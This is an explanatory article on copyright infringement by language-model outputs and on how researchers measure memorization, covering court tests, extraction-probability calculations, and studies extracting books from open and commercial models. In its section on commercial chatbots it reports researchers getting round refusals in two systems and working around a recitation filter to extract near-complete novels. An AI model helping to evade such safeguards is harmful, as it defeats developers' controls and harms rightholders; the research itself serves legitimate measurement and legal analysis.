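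These tests can give surprising results. The tattoo artist Kat Von D traced Jeffrey Sedlik's photograph of Miles Davis and reproduced it as a photorealistic tattoo. A jury nevertheless found that the two images did not share a similar concept and feel, according to Haug Partners' *Intrinsic Test Called into Question as Ninth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in January 2026 because precedent didn't allow it to substitute its own impression for the jury's. One of the judges wrote that calling the tattoo substantially similar would be "an understatement", according to Bloomberg's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace ‘Similarity’ Test*. Another thought the test protected the public's spontaneous impression instead of creators' works. The law professor Eric Goldman told Bloomberg that the similarity tests are "just all vibes" and that he doesn't really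 know how to teach them.

So a rightholder suing in California could prove that a model copied a text and still lose on similarity. That is much less likely with a long verbatim passage, because a jury would have little basis for finding that the two texts differ in feel.

### Three hundred words from a memoir

In 1979 someone secretly gave *The Nation* the typescript of former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs. An editor turned it into a 2,250-word article that quoted 300 to 400 words directly. *Time*, which had agreed to pay $25,000 for the right to print an extract first, then cancelled the deal and withheld the second half of the fee. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that the article was not fair use.

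The typescript ran to 655 pages, so at about 250 words a page, the 300 quoted words would be roughly 0.2% of the book. The appeals court had called the amount infinitesimal, but the US Supreme Court paid more attention to which words were quoted. They came from the chapters on Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon, which a *Time* editor considered the most interesting and moving in the manuscript. *The Nation*'s editor had quoted them because a summary couldn't convey how certain Ford sounded. The justices accepted the trial judge's finding that *The Nation* had taken "the heart of the book". The quotations also made up about 13% of the article, which was built around them.

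*The Nation* conceded that its quotations would infringe unless fair use excused them, so the case did not decide whether 300 words are enough to infringe. The justices weighed the amount taken as one of the four fair use factors. They also counted it heavily against the magazine that Ford's book was unpublished, whereas most books in a training set are published. But the magazine probably lost little by conceding infringement, because courts consider the importance of the copied text as well as its length when they judge substantial similarity. The opinion mentions an earlier case in which copied letters made up less than 1% of the infringing work.

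*The Nation*'s editor testified about why he chose the passages, and the justices treated his reasons as evidence that the passages were important. Because nobody chooses the passages that a chatbot reproduces, a rightholder would need other evidence that a passage matters to the work, for instance that it is a song's refrain or the last page of a mystery.

American courts excuse *de minimis* copying. In *Newton v. Diamond* (2004), the Beastie Boys had sampled a flute recording with a licence for the recording but not for the underlying composition. The Ninth Circuit excused their use of three notes from the composition because an average audience wouldn't recognize the composer's work in the sample. For text, this rule overlaps with the exclusion of short phrases, and together they mean that most matches of a few words don't infringe. They would help less if someone copied the whole of a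 very short poem.

### Eleven words and two seconds

European law can protect much shorter extracts. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, scanned newspapers, searched them for its clients' keywords, and printed each match with the five words on either side. In *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that copying such an eleven-word extract can be reproduction "in part" if the words express the author's own intellectual creation.

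The court reasoned that parts of a work have the same protection as the whole if they share its originality. Single words aren't protected, but an author can be creative in choosing and ordering them, so a sentence or even part of one may be. The court left the Danish courts to decide whether Infopaq's extracts were protected. In 2013 Denmark's Supreme Court ruled that extracts this short can be protected and that Infopaq had infringed, as Fredenslund reported in *Denmark* (2013).

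Eleven words was the length of the extracts that Infopaq's software happened to print, not a legal threshold. Copyright does not protect eleven routine words, but it might protect a shorter phrase that is more original.

The CJEU also noted that Infopaq printed an extract for every match and often searched for several keywords, so the fragments could add up to long stretches of an article. Extracts can add up in a similar way when someone asks a chatbot for a book one passage at a time. It's less clear whether a court would add together short extracts that a chatbot gave to many users.

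Recognizability entered European law through *Pelham*, a dispute over a 1997 hip-hop song whose producers had looped about two seconds of rhythm from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall". The court held that even a very short sample reproduces part of a recording, but it made an exception for artists who modify the sample until it is "unrecognisable to the ear", according to the CJEU's *Sampling without authorisation can infringe a phonogram producer’s rights* (2019). The case concerned the rights of record producers, which protect their investment and don't depend on originality, so its relevance to books and lyrics was at first doubtful.

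In December 2025 the CJEU applied the idea to authors' works in the furniture case *Mio/konektra*. Its *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025) explains that a court must ask whether the accused product recognizably reproduces creative elements of the work. A similar overall impression doesn't matter, and neither does the work's degree of originality. Kat Von D would probably have done worse under this test, because a different "feel" wouldn't have saved her if the photographer's choices of pose and lighting were recognizable in the tattoo.

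Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Author’s own personality reflected in works of applied art?* criticizes the court for moving a test from investors' rights to authors' rights without explanation, and for not saying whose recognition counts. Migliore (2026), in *From Sampling to Generative AI*, sees a possible answer in *Pelham II* (April 2026), where the court referred to a person familiar with the existing work. That ruling concerned the pastiche exception, not infringement, so it isn't certain that the same standard applies to both. If it does, it should help rightholders, because someone who knows a novel well can spot a borrowed sentence that most readers would miss.

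The test in British law is whether the defendant copied a "substantial part" of the work, which courts judge mainly by quality rather than length. The outcome of a 2010 case about newspaper headlines and extracts depended on how much of the author's skill and labour the copier had taken, according to Maitland Chambers' *Newspaper Licensing Agency & 4 Ors v Meltwater Holding BV & Ors* (2010). The judge read that principle together with *Infopaq*, so a British claimant may also succeed over a very short extract.

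### News reports, novels and copyright notices

In the United States, how closely an output must match a work to infringe depends partly on the kind of work. Haviv and colleagues describe a scale from thin to thick protection. News reports and plain product photographs are near the thin end because facts or function dictate much of their content. Only near-identical copying of them infringes, so a rephrased synopsis of a news article is unlikely to. Novels are near the thick end, where a reworded version, even a synopsis, can infringe if it reproduces distinctive characters, relationships or narrative structure.

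European defendants can't rely on this scale in the same way, since *Mio/konektra* makes the degree of originality irrelevant. They can make a similar argument at an earlier stage, because a text that mostly states facts has fewer creative elements to copy.

Copyright can protect a well-developed fictional character across different stories and media. It does not protect the general idea of a detective story, nor does it protect an author's general style, as Bracha (2024) explains in *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production*. Whether a plot is protected depends on how specific it is. A New York judge allowed a claim over ChatGPT's detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* to proceed, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward*.

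A claim under section 1202(b) of the US Copyright Act can require a closer match than infringement does. The section forbids people to remove copyright notices, authors' names and similar information from a work without permission when they know, or should know, that this will help infringement. Some federal courts apply it only if the copy is otherwise identical to the original. In 2024 a California judge dismissed such a claim over GitHub's programming assistant Copilot because the plaintiffs had not shown identical copies of their code. Other courts have rejected this requirement, which is not in the statute. Where courts require identical copies, an output that drops the author's name and changes several words could infringe the copyright without violating section 1202(b).

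### What a 50-token match proves

The researchers conventionally require a match of 50 tokens (about 37 words) to guard against coincidence, so a match that long helps prove actual copying in a lawsuit. But the length of a match doesn't show whether copyright protects the copied words or how much they matter to the work.

Some matches of this length probably don't infringe, such as the opening of a statute or a standard legal disclaimer. Memorization studies may often find such matches, because text that appears on thousands of websites is especially easy to memorize, and some of it is that common because it has become generic. Haviv and colleagues caution that popularity alone doesn't remove protection, so a famous opening line may still be protected.

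The convention can also miss copying that courts would count. For example, *The Nation* took one passage of 31 words, or about 41 tokens, from Ford's account of Nixon's repeated assurances that he was not involved in Watergate. A search for only unbroken 50-token matches would miss it, along with many shorter phrases in the article. The US Supreme Court marked these passages in an appendix as potentially infringing. It included very close paraphrases as well as exact quotations, and considered their combined effect.

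To measure infringement, researchers would therefore have to add up separate matches, remove unprotected material and consider what remains in the context of the whole work. A computer can easily add up the matches, but the other two steps require legal judgment, and judges disagree about them.

### Four outputs under both tests

Suppose a chatbot produces four outputs, each based on a different protected work in its training data. None of the text was in the prompt, and the chatbot did not retrieve it from the web.

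| Output | Meets the 50-token convention? | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 consecutive words from a novel | No, about 16 tokens | Probably not infringing | Infringing if the words are original enough |
| 50 tokens from a news report | Yes, just | Depends on how much is fact | Likely infringing unless the facts dictated the wording |
| A full song lyric | Usually, by a wide margin | Infringing unless fair use applies | Infringing unless an exception applies |
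| A close paraphrase of a novel's chapter | No | May infringe if it keeps the characters and detailed plot | May infringe if creative elements are recognizable |

One of *The Nation*'s quotations was about twelve words long, and in it Ford explained that he had to get "the monkey off my back". An American court would probably dismiss that quotation, on its own, as a stock phrase. A more distinctive sentence of that length might qualify for protection in Europe, but the rightholder would still have to address the possibility of coincidence, because the CJEU has confirmed that independent creation doesn't infringe and twelve matching words are weak evidence of copying. A high extraction probability would make the case much stronger, especially if a negative control produced few such matches.

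**A news report.** If the 37 or so words state that a central bank raised interest rates, by how much and when, an American court would probably find no infringement, because nearly everything in them is fact and there are few ways to write that sentence. If they are a reporter's vivid description of the bank's governor facing the press, even thin protection covers verbatim copying. A court would exclude any words quoted from the governor, as the US Supreme Court excluded quotations from third parties when it marked up *The Nation*'s article. The developer could still argue that the extract is fair use, or that it is trivial because it is less than 5% of an 800-word report. The argument about size is weaker in Europe, because *Infopaq* also concerned newspaper articles and its extracts were less than a third as long.

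**A lyric** is the easiest of the four cases, because the output contains the whole work. A few wrong words would make little difference, since the rest would still be recognizable. The developer would have to rely on a defence, and Migliore thinks the European exception for pastiche probably wouldn't cover regurgitated text. A pastiche must differ noticeably from the original and engage with it in a recognizable artistic or creative dialogue.

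**A paraphrased chapter.** A paraphrase that follows a novel scene by scene, with the same characters and the same turns in their conversations, could infringe in both places even if it shares no long run of words with the book. The American result would depend partly on the court, since a California jury would also have to find the two works similar in concept and feel. Pastiche is a more plausible defence here than for the lyric, but a summary that merely saves someone from reading the chapter doesn't engage with it creatively. If the chapter came from a history book, the paraphrase might take only facts and theories, as the television show did in *Nash*. A filter that blocked only 50-token matches would let either paraphrase through.

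## Laboratory measurement on open-weight models: the probability of extracting a passage

Lemley and Cooper's test for a copy depends on how much effort it takes to get a work out of a model. Part of that effort is determined by the chance that a given prompt produces a given passage, which researchers can calculate for an open-weight model without generating any text.

### From one passage to a whole book

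A researcher can calculate how likely a model is to continue a page of *The Great Gatsby* correctly by giving it the whole passage at once, including the true continuation. At each position, the model computes the probability of every token that might come next, and the researcher records the probability of the token Fitzgerald wrote. Multiplying these probabilities across the continuation gives the extraction probability. Engineers call this teacher forcing because the software supplies the correct token at every step, whatever the model would have generated. The researcher could instead prompt the model with the first lines thousands of times and count the correct answers, but that takes much more computation.

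The calculation takes a single pass through the model. But it requires the model's probabilities, which a company that offers only a chat window doesn't normally disclose.

In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues apply this calculation to a whole text with a sliding window of 100 tokens, using the first 50 as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. They move the window ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. The windows overlap because outsiders usually don't know how a developer divided a book into pieces for training, and because a passage may be easier to extract from one starting point than from another a few words later.

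The calculation assumes sampling at temperature 1 from the 40 most probable tokens, so if even one of the target's tokens ranks 41st or lower, the whole target has a probability of zero. A target counts as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, or one run in 1,000. To reach that threshold, its 50 tokens need an average probability of about 87% each (a geometric mean, since the probabilities multiply).

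A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie inside at least one extracted target. Researchers can recalculate coverage with a higher probability threshold, such as 10% or 50%, to see how much of the book is easy to extract.

One of the best-known sentences in *The Great Gatsby* calls Tom and Daisy Buchanan "careless people". When prompted with the first 25 tokens of that sentence, Llama 1 30B, an early Meta model, produces the remaining 32 exactly in about 35% of runs, so extracting them takes about three attempts on average.

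### How many attempts a passage takes

Researchers used to test each passage once, with greedy decoding, and record whether the model reproduced it. Many reports that companies publish with new models still do this. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaced this yes-or-no result with two numbers, the number of attempts n and a probability p. It defines a passage as (n, p)-discoverably extractable if a model, prompted with the text that precedes the passage, has a probability of at least p of producing an exact copy at least once in n independent attempts.

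The two numbers are linked by the extraction probability, written here as q. One attempt fails with probability 1 − q. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The definition requires

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p.

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − q) ≤ log(1 − p). Since log(1 − q) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

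n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

For a 90% chance of obtaining a passage with q = 0.01, the right-hand side is log 0.1 / log 0.99, or about 229.1, so 230 attempts are needed. With q = 0.001, the number rises to 2,302. The table gives the number of attempts needed for three levels of confidence.

| Extraction probability per attempt | 50% chance of success | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
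| 50% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

If a passage is extracted in one run in 1,000, the first success takes 1,000 runs on average, but 1,000 runs have only about a 63% chance of producing the passage at least once. The formula also assumes that every attempt uses the same prompt and settings. A person who rewords the prompt after each failure may do better or worse than the formula predicts.

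Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by sampling 1,000 continuations of each of 250 passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated ones. They then applied it to 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which were in the training data of Pythia, a family of small open models. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the target passages with greedy decoding, while sampling could produce up to 9.04% with unlimited attempts, nearly seven times as many.

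So the greedy figure understates what someone could extract with many attempts and overstates what they could extract with few. For a 99.9% chance of obtaining a passage, the share of extractable emails doesn't reach the greedy figure until about 169 attempts. Even for a 50% chance, it takes about 17. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model with the same training data, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts.

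Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't recommend values for n and p because they think the right tolerance depends on the information. If a passage contains a credit card number, one successful extraction in many attempts may be enough to do harm, because a thief can check whether the number works. A stock phrase matters less, even if the model produces it on every attempt.

Other researchers have applied the same formula to diffusion language models, which needn't generate text from left to right (*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). For these models, q is the product of the probabilities of recovering each token at the step when the model fills it in.

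### Two hundred books, fourteen models

Average extraction rates for language models are low, and AI companies have cited this in court to argue that memorization is a rare bug. Cooper and colleagues found the highest average rate in Llama 3.1 70B, where only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3 met the 0.1% threshold. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that spread through file-sharing.

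But a copyright claim concerns a particular work, so the researchers also tested 200 books one by one. They drew 100 at random from Books3 and chose the other 100 by hand, including books by the authors suing Meta in *Kadrey*, popular novels and a few obscure academic titles. They ran every book through 14 models. Ten of these, the Llama and Pythia models, had Books3 in their training data. The developers of three others (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google) hadn't disclosed whether they used Books3. The last, Microsoft's Phi 4, served as a control because Microsoft had not trained it on whole copyrighted books.

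Most models yielded almost nothing from most books beyond the copyright notice. Typical examples are David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly*, Graham Greene's *The Third Man*, and most of the books by the *Kadrey* plaintiffs. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, and its coverage of the first *Harry Potter* book was about 96%. The table compares the *Harry Potter* book with *Sandman Slim* at three stricter thresholds.

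| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or higher | At 10% or higher | At 50% or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

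More than two-fifths of *Harry Potter* is in passages that Llama 3.1 70B reproduces exactly at least half the time. A lawyer for Meta could cite the 0.6% average and a lawyer for J. K. Rowling the 96% figure, and both would be accurate.

All three models were trained on the book, so its presence in the training data doesn't explain the differences between them. Size explains some of the differences, since larger models generally memorize more. Newer Llama models also tend to memorize more than older ones of a similar size. Differences between companies can be just as large: Llama 3.1 70B covers about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba cover roughly 4% and 6%. Models memorize more of popular books, probably because reviews, blogs and fan sites repeat so much of their text. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two regions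 of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain quotations that many websites reproduce.

These results don't support a confident guess about an untested book. They varied even between books by the same author, such as Ta-Nehisi Coates. Cooper and colleagues also chose half of the 200 sampled books by hand, partly for fame, so the share of heavily memorized books in the sample isn't an estimate for Books3 as a whole.

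### The whole of *Harry Potter* from four words

Each window starts with 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage doesn't mean that anyone can generate a book in one go. To test whether Llama 3.1 70B could continue on its own, Cooper and colleagues gave it only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first line of *Harry Potter*.

The software used beam search, keeping eight candidate continuations at each step. The model generated 50 tokens, the software added them to the prompt, and the model generated the next 50. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the software dropped the oldest 50 each time it added new ones, so after the first few pages, the prompt contained only text that the model had generated.

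The procedure needed help only at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to produce an end-of-text marker. The researchers' program replaced the marker with the next heading, such as "CHAPTER THREE". Someone who didn't own the book could have done the same. The rest of the procedure was about 100 lines of standard code, and it produced the near-perfect copy described earlier.

A single wrong word could have changed the rest of the story, since all the later text depends on it. Evidently the model had memorized the text well enough to return to it after small errors. Beam search involves no chance, so the same settings and hardware produce the same result. The researchers tried only a handful of settings before finding ones that worked. They describe the result as an extreme case, and most of the books they tested have far too little memorized text for the procedure to succeed.

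### Copies with small differences

The measurements so far count only exact matches. An output that adds one comma to the passage counts as a miss, just like an output about something else, although a court would treat the two differently. Counting near-verbatim copies is much harder because there are so many possible ones. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change at most two tokens in a 50-token passage.

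One could estimate the total probability of near-verbatim copies of a passage by generating outputs and counting the copies, but a reliable estimate for a passage near the 0.1% threshold takes about 100,000 outputs. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) present a method that uses roughly as much computation as generating 20 outputs.

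Their method starts from the prompt and extends it one token at a time. At each step it tries the 40 most probable tokens after every candidate, then keeps the 20 most probable candidates. At the last step it keeps all the candidates, which leaves up to 800 complete continuations, each with a known exact probability. The researchers then add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

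The sum is a lower bound on the true near-verbatim extraction probability, because the search may have discarded other close copies along the way. For memorized text, it is usually close to the true value. Any token other than the most probable one has a probability of at most one half, so ten such tokens would put a continuation below the 0.1% threshold. A continuation that meets the threshold can therefore depart from the most probable token at no more than nine of the 50 steps, and a search that keeps the most probable candidates will probably find it.

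Llama 1 13B reproduces one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly in about 14% of runs. Counting close copies raises the figure to at least 72%. The researchers also ran a larger test on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B and extracted the following shares.

| Method | Exact matches only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

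A study that used greedy decoding and exact matching would thus have found less than a quarter of the passages that the newer method found. The gap grows with the size of the model. On *The Great Gatsby*, allowing five edits added 76 passages for the smallest Llama 2 model and 1,606 for the largest. In 1,289 of those 1,606, the exact text had a probability of zero. (The passages overlap, so they don't represent 1,606 separate parts of the novel.)

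Many of the edits are trivial. In one passage, which had a near-verbatim probability of about 78%, the model added a space after a dash. A reader wouldn't notice the change, and it wouldn't matter under the American and European tests for infringing outputs. Cooper and colleagues' measure is therefore more relevant to a copyright dispute, though it still misses paraphrases, which usually change far more than five tokens in 50.

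### Why researchers require 50 tokens

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tested how long a match must be to rule out coincidence. They used OLMo 2 32B because its training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the training data cutoff and, as a negative control, 5,000 similar passages from entries dated 2024, after the cutoff. Each prompt was 50 tokens long.

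With a target of only ten tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly under greedy decoding. It also completed 1.84% of the control passages, which were supposed to be outside the training data, so about 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84 divided by 7.54) would be expected from good guessing. With a target of 50 tokens, the model completed 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the 5,000 controls, which turned out to be in the training data.

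The 50-token convention is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a 45-token match of very unusual text may be better evidence of memorization than a 50-token match of a legal disclaimer. A more careful approach is to set the threshold from the control passages. If a researcher has 5,000 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a passage counts as memorized only if its probability is higher than that of the fifth-highest control.

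At a strict setting of this kind, a ten-token passage needed a probability above 95%, whereas a 50-token passage needed only about 9 in a million. Short passages produce more matches, but far fewer of those matches indicate memorization. After subtracting the false positives expected at the 0.1% rate, the researchers found memorization in 2.64% of the 50-token passages and 1.06% of the ten-token ones.

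Even a long output doesn't show that a model memorized the text if the prompt was built to produce it. One published method searches for an artificial prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as extracted if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With this method, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to output a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

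A dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study that retrained commercial models to reproduce books, shows how much the choice of minimum length can matter. The study reported that some models could reproduce 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects that this figure counts runs of as few as five words, pooled from 100 outputs for every excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam, and a late-night walk down to the marsh, a capable model may well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having been trained on the book.

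The study had no control with books that the models couldn't have seen, but one run used a version of GPT-4o that the authors had retrained on synthetic stories instead of real books. The same coverage measure gave 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale* in that run, although the longest exact match in any one output was 18 words. The authors called this near-zero extraction. Cooper replies that they can't treat 19.4% as almost nothing in a control and as a fifth of a book in the main results. This objection seems right, but it applies only to the coverage figure. Cooper accepts that the study also contains genuine extractions hundreds of words long.

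### Controls for whole books

Cooper and colleagues ran more than 300 control experiments for the 200-book study, some of them on four books published in 2025, after Llama's training. In Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the highest probability for any passage, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, was around one in 10 quadrillion, far below the 0.1% threshold.

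The researchers also tested Phi 4 on Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and four small areas of the book met the threshold. They included verses from the King James Bible and part of Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention, which Coates quotes and which Phi 4 had presumably learned from other sources. So a successful extraction is good evidence that the passage was in the training data, but it doesn't prove that the developer copied it from the plaintiff's book.

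These controls suggest that the 0.1% threshold is far stricter than it needs to be for detecting memorization. To measure by how much, Cooper and colleagues paired four books from Books3 with later books by the same authors. For *The Hunger Games* they used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel in the same series. The later book repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was certainly in the training data, so they first removed such quotations. They then treated the probability of the most probable remaining passage in each later book as the highest that unmemorized text could reach.

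For Llama 3.1 70B, the resulting thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. The lower end is close to the 7 in 10²⁷ calculated earlier for ordinary prose in which every token has a probability of 0.3. By this standard, the model had memorized 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and essentially none of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

Each threshold depends on a single control book, and a different book might have contained a more predictable sentence and set a higher threshold. Even with a threshold 100,000 times higher, though, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still qualified.

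Almost none of this newly detected text could be extracted in practice. A 95% chance of generating a passage with probability 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At 1,000 attempts a second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a generous limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, exact extraction covers 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*, or 18.7% with up to five edits.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if its probability is higher than that of comparable unseen text and someone would be almost certain to obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. Their figure of 100,000 attempts is only an illustration. The number a court should treat as realistic is a legal question and cannot be derived from the probabilities.

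The measurement studies described here support each other, but they aren't independent, because Cooper co-wrote nearly all of them, including the paper by Hayes and colleagues. But the models are public, and Cooper and colleagues have released the code for the book study, so a rightholder or developer who doubts a figure can recalculate it.

### What the prompter already has

The window method suits a researcher who owns the book. Someone who wanted to assemble the whole text with it would need about half of the text for the prompts, and might need 1,000 attempts at each missing piece. Cooper and colleagues say that no one would realistically pirate a book this way.

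Longer prompts raise the measured coverage but make this difficulty worse. Llama 3.1 70B covers about 12.5% of *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Both figures are valid evidence of what is in the weights, since the model still has to supply the next 50 tokens. But with 800-token prompts, the prompter provides 94% of each window. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without its prompt length, and one obtained with long prompts is weak evidence of whether the model could replace the book for a reader who hasn't bought it. *Harry Potter* is an exception, because a four-word prompt was enough.

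The experiments also use base models, which continue whatever text they receive. A production system has filters and further training to refuse some requests, so its extraction probability for the same passage can be quite different.

Finally, an extraction probability measures how likely a model is to produce a passage after a particular prompt, not how often people type that prompt. If the probability is 0.1% and a million people each enter the opening of the passage, about 1,000 of them will receive the rest, but if only ten people enter it, probably none will. Researchers choose the prompts themselves, so they can't tell from their results how often users receive the passage without records of what users type.

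## Tests of commercial chatbots: what can be extracted, and at what cost

Most people use language models through commercial services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and many copyright lawsuits concern them. Outside researchers can prompt these systems and read the answers, but they can't inspect the weights or, usually, the probabilities. They have still extracted long passages from several production systems, including nearly complete copies of two copyrighted novels. How much this helps a rightholder depends partly on what the researchers had to do, and pay, to get the text.

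### Why a chatbot is harder to measure

Without the probabilities, a researcher has to generate outputs and count the matches. Cooper and colleagues calculate that it takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage that appears in 1% of outputs. Doing this for each of the roughly 27,000 windows in *The Great Gatsby* would take about eight million outputs, and would still miss roughly three-quarters of any passages that appear in 0.1% of outputs, the threshold in the 200-book study.

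Developers also train chatbots to hold a conversation, so a chatbot that receives half a page of a novel may comment on it or ask what the user wants instead of continuing it. Users have little control over decoding and normally can't choose beam search, the method that produced the whole of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B.

Refusals and filters make the results harder to interpret. Suppose a model would reproduce a passage in half of its answers, but its safeguards block 99% of those. Users then see the passage in 0.5% of answers. An unprotected model that had memorized the passage far more weakly could produce it at the same rate. An outsider can't easily tell the two systems apart, but the difference matters a great deal if a court has to decide whether the weights are a copy.

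The companies don't publish their training data, so a researcher has to rely on the length of the matches to show that a model was trained on a book. Companies also change their systems with little notice, which can make an experiment impossible to repeat a few months later.

### Thirteen books and four systems

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to extract thirteen books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. The tests ran in August and September 2025 through the companies' interfaces for software developers. Eleven of the books were still under copyright in the United States. Most of the thirteen were books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so the results can't be used to estimate how much these systems memorize of books in general.

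The researchers gave each system a short passage from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the answer was close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more without supplying more of the book. Gemini and Grok complied with the initial request. For Claude and GPT-4.1, they first had to bypass the safeguards, and they allowed up to 10,000 attempts per book. GPT-4.1 often needed 10 to 1,000 times as many attempts as Claude.

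The researchers scored the results by looking for stretches of output that matched the book in the right order. They joined neighbouring stretches separated by only a few words, then discarded any that still had fewer than 100 matching words. The score is the number of matching words left, divided by the length of the book. This method is much stricter than the 50-token convention (about 37 words) and misses some real copying, such as passages that come out in the wrong order.

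The table gives the results for the first *Harry Potter* book.

| System | Safeguards on the opening request | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim stretch | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Researchers got round them | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None met | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
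| Grok 3 | None met | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Researchers got round them | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984* and of two public-domain books, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 4% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer book, is about 3,700. By comparison, *The Nation* lost a copyright case in the Supreme Court over 300 to 400 quoted words.

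For each system and book, Ahmed and colleagues mostly report the single run that recovered the most text, using settings chosen to work well for that system. None of these percentages is an extraction probability. They warn against ranking the companies by these figures, because the settings differed. "None met" in the table applies only to the opening request. Google's filter for recited text interrupted early Gemini runs, and the researchers changed their approach to avoid it.

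GPT-4.1's low score is hard to interpret because the model stopped at the end of the first chapter and refused to go on. The researchers extracted more with a more intensive procedure that supplied more of each book's real text, so the low score doesn't establish that the model had memorized little else. GPT-4.1 could also refuse a request and later fulfil an identical one, so a single refusal is weak evidence that it would refuse the same request again.

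As a negative control, the researchers tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after training had ended for all four models. Extraction failed at the opening request on every system. The same happened with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in Books3, which suggests the procedure doesn't produce long matches from just any book.

The scoring doesn't count paraphrase. GPT-4.1 scored 0% on *A Game of Thrones*, yet its continuation retold the opening scene, with the same young knight fighting the same pale creatures in the snow. Ahmed and colleagues noticed such text from all four systems but didn't measure it. As with the paraphrased chapter discussed earlier, an American court could find that some of it infringes.

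### The *New York Times* exhibits

The *New York Times* used a similar method before it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. One exhibit to its complaint contains 100 examples in which GPT-4, prompted with the beginning of a *Times* article, continued it in nearly the newspaper's own words, often for several paragraphs. (The complaint has other examples from products that search the web, which reveal little about the weights.)

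OpenAI said in a February 2024 motion that the *Times* had paid someone to "hack" its products. It said that producing the results took tens of thousands of attempts and prompts that broke its terms of use, and that the prompts included parts of the articles, nearly all of which were already on other public websites. The *Times* answered that it had simply entered the first few words or sentences of its own articles.

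OpenAI's total for the number of attempts doesn't show how many articles GPT-4 memorized or how reliably it reproduces them. Suppose there were 20,000 attempts. If the *Times* tried a different article each time and 100 worked, then GPT-4 had memorized few of the articles, but it may reproduce those 100 almost every time. If the *Times* instead tried 100 articles 200 times each and got one success per article, the extraction probability is around 0.5%, and an ordinary reader who entered the same opening would almost certainly get something else.

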